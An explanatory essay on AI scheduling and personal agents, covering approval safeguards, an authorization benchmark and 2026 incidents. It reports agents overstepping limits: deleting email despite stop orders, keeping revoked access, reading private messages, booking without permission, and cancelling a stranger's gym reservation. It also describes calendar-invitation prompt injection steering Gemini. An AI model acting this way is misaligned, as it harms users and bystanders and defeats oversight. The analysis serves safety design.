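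Under the simpler rule in Mistral AI's *Safety and approvals*, its agent Work asks before it creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes anything in an outside system. This rule is easy to understand, but it requires approval for a private hold as well as a cancellation. If the rule depended on how hard an action is to reverse, Work would ask Dana about the cancellation but not the hold.

Even a precise permission is broader than most requests. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026), which concerns companies running several agents on shared systems, points out that permissions go with a role and change slowly, while assignments go with a task and can change every hour. In January, Dana might give her agent permission to edit her whole calendar, then in March ask it to move one meeting. The agent would still have permission to move all her other meetings, even though she hasn't asked it to.

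### How often agents exceed their authority

In October 2026, Zhang, Li and colleagues at Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill published a test of this problem. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* gives the example of Emily, who asks her agent to suggest which emails she could archive or delete. The agent lists them, but it also archives some threads and deletes a few promotions. She loses nothing important, but she hadn't asked it to archive or delete anything.

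The researchers collected 44 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. From these they built 286 tasks in ten areas of life, including 38 in office work and 26 in travel. For each task, they wrote down the user's instruction, what would count as finishing the task, and one or more specific actions that the instruction didn't authorize. They counted an agent as exceeding its authority if it took any of those actions, whether or not it did harm or finished the task.

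Every task also contained something that might lead the agent to take an unauthorized action. In some tasks, the instruction was vague, or an old instruction still seemed to apply. In others, someone without authority made the action sound reasonable, as a colleague might by telling Dana's agent, "She won't mind if we move this." Some tasks contained a malicious message, such as a forged approval. The software never blocked the unauthorized action, but the agent could always finish the task without it.

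Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, each with low and high reasoning effort and in three harnesses. Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs. Across the 24 combinations of model, effort and harness, the rate ranged from 10.5% for one using GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for one using GLM 5.3.

This isn't the rate to expect in everyday use, because not every ordinary request contains a temptation. For these tasks, the figure may be too low, because it counts only the unauthorized actions the researchers had listed. A language model judged the runs, and a human who checked 100 of them agreed with it on 97.

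More capable agents won't necessarily be better at staying within their authority. The rate at which agents exceeded it was almost the same, 19.1%, in runs where they finished the task. Extra reasoning made no significant difference overall: the rate was 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. In 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents exceeded their authority more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than under malicious ones (17.6%). Developers may have trained them more to recognize attacks than to notice when a friendly request goes beyond their instructions.

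In 91 other pairs, the researchers varied whether the unauthorized action would directly harm somebody's safety, privacy, money or similar interests. The rates were 17.9% with such harm and 20.8% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The seriousness of the violation seems to have had little effect on the agents' behavior, so a scheduling assistant may not be more careful by default with the director's meeting than with a vendor's.

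Agents that asked the user something before finishing exceeded their authority in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for agents that didn't ask. Asking may have helped, since the simulated user refused any unauthorized action the agent proposed. But the agents may also have asked more often on tasks where the limits were easier to see. The simulated user also always answered, so the result doesn't show what would happen with Dana at the clinic.

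### Three cases from 2026

Real incidents are harder to interpret than tests, because the evidence is often one person's account. In February, Summer Yue, an AI safety researcher at Meta, posted on X that her agent had deleted her email. The agent ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program for personal agents. Yue said she had told it to wait for her approval, and that it kept going despite her orders to stop. Axios describes the losses as files on her Mac, so reports differ even on what the agent deleted. The account is Yue's own, but she seems a credible witness, since the story is rather embarrassing for somebody in her job.

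Her limit on the agent and her attempt to stop it both failed in this case, perhaps because both were messages that the model had to read and act on. Zhang and colleagues' tasks include collections so large that the agent loses track of an important detail it saw early on, and a full inbox could have the same effect on an instruction to wait. A stop order is more likely to work if it bypasses the model, for example by ending the program or cutting off its access to the account.

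In August, the agent from the start-up Instinct reportedly sent an email without its user's approval and still had access after the user had revoked it. Sending the email would mean the agent exceeded its limits, but the failure to cut off its access would be more worrying, because people revoke access when they no longer trust an agent to obey them.

The claim about access needs more proof than the claim about the email. An agent may seem to have access when it is only repeating information it saved earlier. A user may think she has revoked access when she has only changed a setting. In ChatGPT, for instance, changing an app's permission doesn't disconnect the app, so the user has to disconnect the account separately.

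There is much more evidence about Muse. *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (Paul, 2026), a Reuters report from November, covers more than two dozen internal posts by Meta employees. One employee was discussing fishing weather with Muse when it added the balances of two bank accounts. He had never told it about any bank account and feared the figures belonged to somebody else. Another said Muse had reminded her to answer her sister on Signal, an encrypted messaging service, although she hadn't given it access to other apps. *‘An extreme privacy violation’* (Constantin, 2026) mentions a third, who said Muse had booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission.

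Reuters confirmed part of the Signal story. With help from staff at Signal and the AI Now Institute, a non-profit that studies AI's effects on society, it asked Muse to read Signal messages on several devices. On an Android phone, Muse read them through its permission to see notifications. On an Apple laptop, it used screenshots and accessibility tools. In both cases it bypassed Meta's tool for connecting apps. The same requests failed on an iPhone.

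The test showed that Muse could read the messages on two kinds of device. Because the testers asked it to, we can't tell from the test whether Muse does so unprompted. Reuters couldn't determine whether the bank balances were real or invented. The account of the Airbnb booking comes from one employee. If it is accurate, the limit didn't prevent the booking, which couldn't be undone because it was non-refundable.

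Meta's spokesperson, Daniel Roberts, called the examples "isolated incidents". He said that many of the apparent mix-ups between accounts were hallucinations, information the model had made up, and that Meta had already dealt with them. According to Constantin, a member of Meta's Superintelligence team had similarly told colleagues that built-in prompts push Muse to contact users between sessions, and that it seemed to invent messages in response. This is plausible, and it would mean that no private data had leaked. But the assistant would still be sending users invented messages, and one about a moved meeting could send Dana across town.

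Roberts also said that Muse can access other apps only through permissions that users explicitly grant. That is hard to reconcile with the Signal case, in which one employee found that Muse had permission to read Android notifications by default. Even a user who knowingly allowed Muse to read notifications might not realize that this let it read her private messages.

An incident from September shows the same gap between what a user agrees to and what he expects. Matt Robb, a seller in Toronto, used Muse to handle a listing on Facebook Marketplace. *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (Sood, 2026) reports that Muse agreed a price with a buyer, gave out Robb's address and arranged a pickup without his realizing that anybody was coming. Robb posted screenshots, and Meta said it was investigating. *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace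 Replies* (EconoTimes, 2026), which draws on reporting by The Guardian, says Robb had a standing setting that allowed Muse to reply to messages, but he expected it to ask again before a visit. Muse may therefore have stayed within its permission, since a reply to a buyer can be enough to arrange a visit.

### Whether approval keeps the user in charge

OpenAI, Meta and Mistral AI all use some version of the same safeguard, in which the agent asks for approval before it does anything consequential. The argument that this keeps the user in charge has four premises:

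1. The product correctly identifies which actions are consequential.
2. Something outside the model enforces the limits.
3. The user reads each request before answering it.
4. If something still goes wrong, a stop order takes effect.

The first premise looks doubtful for calendars because an action's importance depends on its details, as with the director's flight. Answering a buyer is trivial unless the answer contains a home address. A product that sorts actions by type will miss such cases. Looking for harm isn't enough either, since 36.6% of the excesses that Zhang and colleagues observed occurred in tasks with no direct harm.

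Meta's design reflects the second premise. Sentinel is separate from Muse, and SiliconANGLE reports that it checks whether an existing policy authorizes whatever Muse is trying to send out. This check should stop a model that has forgotten an instruction, but it can only enforce the permissions that exist. If a user has allowed Muse to read all her notifications, a check that follows her permissions would not stop it from reading the ones from Signal. The remedy is narrower permissions, some of which have to come from device makers. In the week of the Reuters report, Apple changed its operating system to give people more control over how agents use their data.

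The third premise often fails because people approve requests out of habit. Meta's executives told Axios that they were aware of this, and they designed Muse to ask only about sensitive actions and let lower-risk ones proceed if the user has already authorized them. This is reasonable, but it makes the first premise more important, since an agent that rarely asks must choose the right things to ask about.

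Yue's account, if accurate, is a counterexample to the fourth premise, and so is the report about Instinct. OpenAI partly addresses the problem in ChatGPT agent, its tool for working on websites, with a "watch mode" that requires the user to supervise the agent on certain sites. OpenAI acknowledges that its safeguards don't eliminate all risks. Supervision gives the user a chance to stop the agent in time, but it removes much of the benefit of delegating.

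Several imperfect safeguards can add up to a good one when they back each other up, as undoing does when a limit fails. This defense doesn't apply to approval requests, which protect the user only if the first three premises all hold. Suppose Dana's agent is about to do something she would hate. To use invented numbers, the product recognizes the action as consequential 90% of the time, the outside check works 95% of the time, and Dana reads carefully enough to refuse half the time. The request then prevents only about 43% of such actions.

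A flat ban does better, because it doesn't depend on Dana reading anything or on the product estimating how much an action matters. If the outside check can recognize the banned action, the ban works 95% of the time. It also blocks the action when she does want it, so it suits actions she almost never wants the agent to take, such as cancelling on her director, which she can still do herself. Approval makes more sense for actions she often wants but can't easily take back, such as declining a colleague's invitation, as long as there are few enough requests that she reads each one. The agent can place private holds without asking.

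Meta's terms of service hold users responsible for what Muse does. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has argued that companies don't need industry-wide safety standards because they already have reasons to build safe products, including the risk of being sued. The terms weaken his argument somewhat, since they shift part of that risk to the user. It seems fair to hold Dana responsible for a cancellation she read and approved, but much less fair if the agent relied on a permission that was on by default or carried on after she told it to stop.

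## The other people on the calendar

Only Dana can set the agent's permissions, stop it or undo its actions. The five people she was going to meet at 3 pm will probably learn of a delay only when her agent announces it. Horvitz's rule doesn't protect them, because it counts only Dana's utilities.

### Whose costs the agent should count

Suppose the agent is choosing between three actions at 2:30. The table gives the cost of each to everyone involved, in invented units.

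| Action | Dana | Director | Each of four colleagues | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay to 3:30 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 13 |
| Move to tomorrow | 3 | 2 | 1 | 9 |
| Start without Dana | 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 8 |

Delaying the meeting is the best option for Dana but the worst for the group, so an agent that serves only her will delay it. An agent that considers the effects on everyone will start the meeting without her.

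Most people would probably want something in between. Say the agent multiplies other people's costs by a weight, w, before adding them to Dana's. Its choice then depends on w, which Dana has very likely never thought about. The delay costs 1 + 12w, moving the meeting to tomorrow costs 3 + 6w, and starting without her costs 5 + 3w. The agent should delay if w is below 1/3, start without her if w is above 2/3, and otherwise move the meeting to tomorrow.

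Dana could decide how much weight the agent gives to her colleagues' inconvenience. If she cares about them, sparing them inconvenience is already part of what she wants, and the agent can give it the same weight she does. But then how well the agent protects their time depends on how considerate she is. The company that makes the agent has a commercial reason to set the weight low, because it sells the agent to her and not to them.

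A better argument for counting everyone's costs in full is that people take turns at being late. Suppose each of the six is late once, with the same total costs each time. If all the agents are selfish, each person loses 13 units on average over the six occasions. If all the agents minimize the total, each loses 8. (Any one person would do better still with the only selfish agent in the group, which is why the arrangement is fragile.)

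That argument doesn't cover people who never get a turn. A job candidate will never keep Dana's company waiting, and a junior colleague may not dare to. The reason to count their inconvenience has to be fairness, and they are also the people least likely to complain.

The agent also has to estimate the burden on the other attendees. Friday's penalty for rescheduling depended partly on the number of attendees, which is easy to count but doesn't show who has a plane to catch and who has a free afternoon. Asking all five people would be more accurate, but it would interrupt each of them, and some might exaggerate.

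### What colleagues learned from Electric Elves

Electric Elves gave each Friday its user's location and also put everyone's location on a web page so that colleagues could find each other. In their 2008 paper on the project's lessons, Tambe and colleagues describe how the page revealed the location of a man who was hiding in his office to get some work done.

The project's records also showed that one researcher was late only for meetings with students. No student could have discovered this alone, since each saw only their own meetings, but the agents' records covered all of them and made the pattern obvious and embarrassing. Ratings of how important people considered their meetings leaked as well. An agent needs something like these ratings to decide which meeting to move, but people don't want to learn that a colleague rated their meeting near the bottom.

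None of this involved an attacker, and the information did harm because it was true. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argues in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) that information carries the norms of the setting in which people shared it, so passing it into another setting can violate privacy even if it was no secret in the first. The man in his office didn't mind Friday knowing where he was, but he objected to everybody else knowing.

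A designer can therefore avoid much of the trouble by separating what the agent uses from what it shares. Dana's agent needs her location to predict when she will arrive. Her colleagues need only the prediction, so the agent can tell them "Dana expects to join at 3:30" and leave out the clinic. People can still draw conclusions over time. If she joins late every second Tuesday, somebody may well guess that she has a regular appointment.

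Users also learned to exploit the agents. In the weekly speaker auction, each user's Friday agent bid according to how able and willing that user was to present, and some people gamed it. A discouraging bid seems less unhelpful than refusing to present in front of the group, because it looks like the result of a calculation.

When some people understate their willingness to present, those who bid honestly present more often. If ten people share the presentations equally, each presents every ten weeks, but if four of them always bid low, the other six each present every six weeks. The auction can't detect this from the bids, because only the users know how willing they are. A plain rota would be harder to manipulate, and so would an auction that gave extra weight to people who hadn't presented lately.

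### Polite lies

Suppose a colleague asks for half an hour on Thursday afternoon. Dana is free but doesn't want to meet him. If her agent declines and gives the real reason, it will insult him. If it gives no reason and her calendar shows the afternoon as free, he can work it out. Tambe and colleagues suggested that agents in offices may need to tell polite lies for their users, because people do this for each other all the time.

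The argument for letting the agent lie is that a small untruth spares the colleague's feelings and protects Dana's privacy, and that an agent that can't tell one is worse at the job than a tactful secretary. The argument against it is that one secretary's white lies do little damage, but if millions of agents invent prior engagements, people will stop believing any agent that reports one, even when it's true. Dana would also have to keep up a story she didn't make up. If the agent writes that she is travelling on Thursday and the colleague sees her in the office that day, she will have to explain why she is there.

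Some agents may refuse anyway. In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic tells its Claude models to avoid even white lies, so an assistant running on Claude might not send the message.

The agent can usually avoid lying by declining without giving a reason, but it has to do this consistently. If it writes "Dana has a board meeting" whenever it has a respectable reason and "Dana can't make it" whenever it doesn't, colleagues will soon learn that the second message means she has no such reason. An agent can avoid this by giving reasons only when Dana tells it to. She can still write her own white lie when she thinks one is called for. Her calendar would also have to hide her free time from colleagues.

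### Writing to people outside the system

In the research group, everyone who got a message from a Friday had their own Friday and knew what it was. The Travel Elves, related agents from the same project, had to deal with people who didn't. The agents monitored a traveller's flights and warned those who needed to know about changes. If a flight was going to arrive late, an agent could fax the hotel the traveller's name and new arrival time and ask the front desk to hold the room.

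The team eventually deployed the Travel Elves at DARPA, the US military's research agency. Knoblock, Ambite and colleagues acknowledge in *Beyond the Elves* (2008) that the deployment did not go as planned, and messages to outsiders caused particular trouble.

These messages are risky because the agent can confirm that it sent a fax but not that anybody understood it. A hotel clerk at midnight has only the fax and can't walk down the corridor to ask about it, as a colleague puzzled by a Friday could. Suppose that the hotel gives away a late guest's room 5% of the time without a message and 1% of the time when the staff understand the message, but that a clerk sometimes mistakes the message for a cancellation and releases the room. If that mistake happens more than about 4% of the time, sending the message makes the traveller more likely to lose the room.

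### Saying that the caller is software

A puzzled recipient ought at least to know what sent the message. In the 2010s, the New York company x.ai (no relation to Elon Musk's xAI) sold an email scheduler called Amy or Andrew Ingram. When a user copied Amy into an email, the scheduler wrote to the other person to find a time. The initials and the email signature hinted that Amy was software, but some people still thought she was a human assistant. They were partly right, because x.ai also employed people to check the software's reading of emails.

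Google provoked an argument in May 2018 with Duplex, a system that phoned businesses to make bookings. In the demonstration, it called a hair salon and a restaurant in a lifelike voice, with "um" and "mm-hmm", and the people who answered showed no sign of realizing that they were talking to software. After critics objected, Google promised that Duplex would identify itself, and in later demonstrations it began calls by saying it was Google's assistant.

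Duplex could detect some calls it couldn't finish and hand them to a human operator. In 2019 Google told *The New York Times* that people placed about a quarter of Duplex calls and intervened in about 15% of the rest. Restaurant staff therefore couldn't be sure whether they were talking to a person or a machine, even if they knew about Duplex.

The best reason for an assistant to disclose that it is software is that the recipient can then decide how to deal with it. A receptionist who knows can speak in short sentences, repeat the date, insist on the customer's phone number, and choose how much small talk to make. If she doesn't know, the caller has made these choices for her. Disclosure also makes errors easier to trace. If "Amy" books the wrong day, it helps to know whether to speak to a person or report a software fault.

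The main argument against disclosure is that it makes people less cooperative, and the evidence for this is fairly strong in sales. In *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) studied sales calls to more than 6,200 customers of a financial company. Chatbots that didn't say they were chatbots sold as much as proficient human staff. When they said so at the start of the call, purchases fell by almost 80%, apparently because customers thought they knew less and cared less.

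An assistant that says it is automated would be nearly useless if restaurants hung up on four in five of its calls. They would probably hang up less often than that, because a booking call, unlike most sales calls, offers the restaurant something it wants. If people do hang up once they know, the information matters to their decision, which is a reason to tell them. The European Union's AI Act similarly requires providers to design AI systems that deal directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious.

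Dana's agent need only include a line such as "I'm an automated assistant writing for Dana" and a way to reach her. Without a way to reach her, people are stuck with the agent's mistakes even if they know it is software.

### The gym waitlist

Disclosure helps people who hear from an agent, but an agent can also affect people it never contacts. Andrew Bird, the head of AI at the Australian software company Affinda, used OpenClaw to book popular classes at his Melbourne gym. ABC News in Australia reported the incident in August 2026. *AI agent hacks gym to get its user a spot* (Tidy, 2026) adds details from a blog post that Bird has since deleted, including that the agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6.

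The agent first found a way to book classes well before the normal booking window opened. Later, when Bird was fourth on the waitlist for another class, he asked the agent whether it could move him to the top. According to News Radio KOTA's *AI agent hacks gym system to move up waitlist* (2026), he didn't ask it to remove anybody. The agent discovered that the booking system let one member cancel another's reservation, and it tried this on the person in first place. This worked, and Bird moved up to third. When he told the agent to undo the cancellation, it replied, "Bad news – I can't add them back," according to TechSpot's *An AI agent was asked to book a gym class* (2026).

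The agent's early bookings got Bird places in classes, but the cancellation got him neither a place nor the top of the waitlist. Several headlines nevertheless suggest that the agent hacked the gym to get him into a class. Suppose there was an 80% chance that at least one place would come free, a 20% chance of at least three, and a 10% chance of at least four. The cancellation would then have raised Bird's chance of getting in from 10% to 20% and cut the other member's from 80% to zero. An agent that gave a stranger's loss more than an eighth of the weight of its user's gain would not have made the cancellation.

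Reports disagree about the date. The AI Incident Database's *Andrew Bird* gives 30 April 2026, and Tidy also puts the incident in April, while Sharma (2026), in *AI agent hacks gym booking system*, implies it happened in the summer. April seems more likely, since Tidy drew on what Bird wrote at the time. A bigger limitation is that nearly all the information comes from Bird and his agent's messages to him, and agents' reports of their own actions are sometimes wrong. The company behind the booking software declined to discuss specific security issues. The other member hasn't spoken publicly, and Gupta (2026), in *Melbourne gym hack shows what happens when AI agents meet weak security*, knew of no formal complaint. But Bird seems unlikely to have invented the incident, because it reflects badly on his profession and he had the agent draft an email reporting the flaw.

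Nobody has settled who was responsible. Hayden Delaney, an Australian technology lawyer, told ABC News that software isn't a legal person under Australian law. *He Just Wanted a Gym Reservation* (Tiarsmith, 2026) reports Delaney's view that liability could fall on the user, the designer of the agent framework, the developer of the model or the operator of the booking system. In Gupta's view, none of them is clearly liable. The question also arises outside Australia. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that by late September OpenAI was facing a lawsuit over attacks by its agents, and Anthropic was warning that liability for autonomous AI remained unsettled.

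Bird could hardly have thought to forbid the agent's method in advance. He asked whether he could move up the waitlist, and a human assistant would have rung the gym or told him no. TechRadar's *I thought asking an AI agent to book a gym class* raises the possibility that he is to blame for setting a goal without limits. That view has some merit, because nobody can move up unless somebody else drops out or loses their turn.

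The booking company deserves some blame for leaving out a basic check. The missing check explains why the cancellation worked, but it doesn't excuse the attempt, any more than an unlocked door excuses walking in. Tiarsmith argues that the cancellation didn't breach Bird's authorization because he was a paying member with a legitimate request. That seems wrong, because his membership entitled him to manage his own bookings but gave neither him nor his agent any right to cancel someone else's.

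For the same reason, an approval request wouldn't have solved the problem. If the agent had asked "Cancel the first person's reservation?" and Bird had tapped "yes", the other member would have been no better off. The safeguards in the previous section check whether the user wants an action. An agent also needs to check whether the user has the right to approve it and, if not, get permission from someone who does.

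The agent described cancelling a real person's reservation as a test, but it hadn't first checked whether it could restore the reservation. To find out what a calendar system allows, a scheduling assistant should experiment on its own user's entries or ask.

### Agents that negotiate with each other

If Dana's colleagues have agents too, the agents can look for a meeting time together. The other attendees then have agents to represent them, which Bird's fellow gym member didn't have. The agents also exchange information about everyone's week in the process.

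Suppose each person is free in half of all half-hour slots, independently of the others. Two agents that propose one slot at a time will need four proposals on average, since a slot suits both people one time in four. Six agents will need 64, because a slot suits all six people only one time in 64. If each agent answers all 64 proposals, it reveals when its user is free or busy across the equivalent of four eight-hour days. Sharing entire calendars would not have reduced privacy much further.

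Maheswaran, Pearce and colleagues (2006), in *Privacy Loss in Distributed Constraint Reasoning*, measured how much scheduling agents could infer about each other from the messages they exchanged. They found that spreading the work among the agents did not by itself protect privacy better than sending everything to one of them. It helped only if the agents were also uncertain about the structure of the wider problem, such as who else had to meet whom.

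Those agents exchanged fixed kinds of message. Agents built on language models write sentences, so they can also explain why a time doesn't suit. *MAGPIE* (Juneja, Pasupulati and colleagues, 2025) set 200 tasks in which agents had to cooperate while each held private information relevant to the outcome. Even with explicit instructions not to reveal it, GPT-5 leaked up to 35.1% of the sensitive information and Gemini 2.5 Pro up to 50.7%. The tasks went well beyond scheduling, and both models have successors, but scheduling agents face a similar pressure to disclose. If an agent says "Dana can't do Tuesday", the other side may make a counter-offer. Saying "Dana has a follow-up at the clinic on Tuesday" ends the discussion, so an agent trying to reach agreement has a reason to say too much.

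Telling the agent to be discreet is therefore a weak safeguard. A stronger one is to withhold private information from the part of the agent that talks to others. In *AirGapAgent* (2024), Bagdasarian, Yi and colleagues split an assistant in two. One part sees the user's data and selects what the task requires, and the other talks to the outside party using only that selection. They tested this design against a message that used a made-up pretext to request more data. The message reduced the share of user data that an ordinary Gemini Ultra agent protected from 94% to 45%, while the divided agent protected 97%. With this design, the part of Dana's agent that negotiates would have a list of free slots but no information about the clinic.

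A person with a better agent may also get better meeting times. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had language models bargain over consumer purchases as buyers and sellers, and found that different models got significantly different results for the people they represented. In scheduling, the stakes are inconvenient times rather than money. If Dana's agent reveals that she could manage 8 am if necessary, an agent that bargains harder will push her to take it.

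### Invitations from strangers

The other side of the negotiation may also be hostile. Anyone who knows Dana's email address can send her an invitation, and her agent will read the title and description to decide what to do with it. A language model receives both its user's instructions and the material it is working on as text, and it doesn't reliably distinguish them, so instructions in a description can steer the agent. When this works, the sender in effect controls decisions about Dana's calendar, although her settings still list her as the only person who can approve anything.

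In *Invitation Is All You Need*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) used text placed in calendar invitations and emails to make Google's Gemini assistant delete events from the user's calendar and operate devices in the user's home. They rated 73% of the threats they analysed as high or critical.

Nassi and colleagues reported the problem to Google before publishing, and Google adopted several defences. Gemini now asks the user to confirm more of its sensitive actions, and Google handles links more strictly and uses classifiers to detect text that seems to contain instructions for the model. The researchers judged that measures like these could reduce the risks to medium or lower.

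The confirmations fail if Dana taps "yes" out of habit, and the classifiers have to recognize wording that an attacker can keep changing. A firmer rule would depend on where the text came from. An invitation could propose a time, and the agent could accept, decline or ask Dana about it, but nothing in the invitation could cause the agent to change any other event or send anything to anyone else. As with Dana's ban on noon meetings, software outside the model would have to enforce this rule.

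Google Calendar also has a setting that adds invitations automatically only when the user knows the sender. This keeps out most strangers, but not an attacker who has taken over a colleague's account. It also delays the invitation from a new client, who has to wait for Dana to notice an email.
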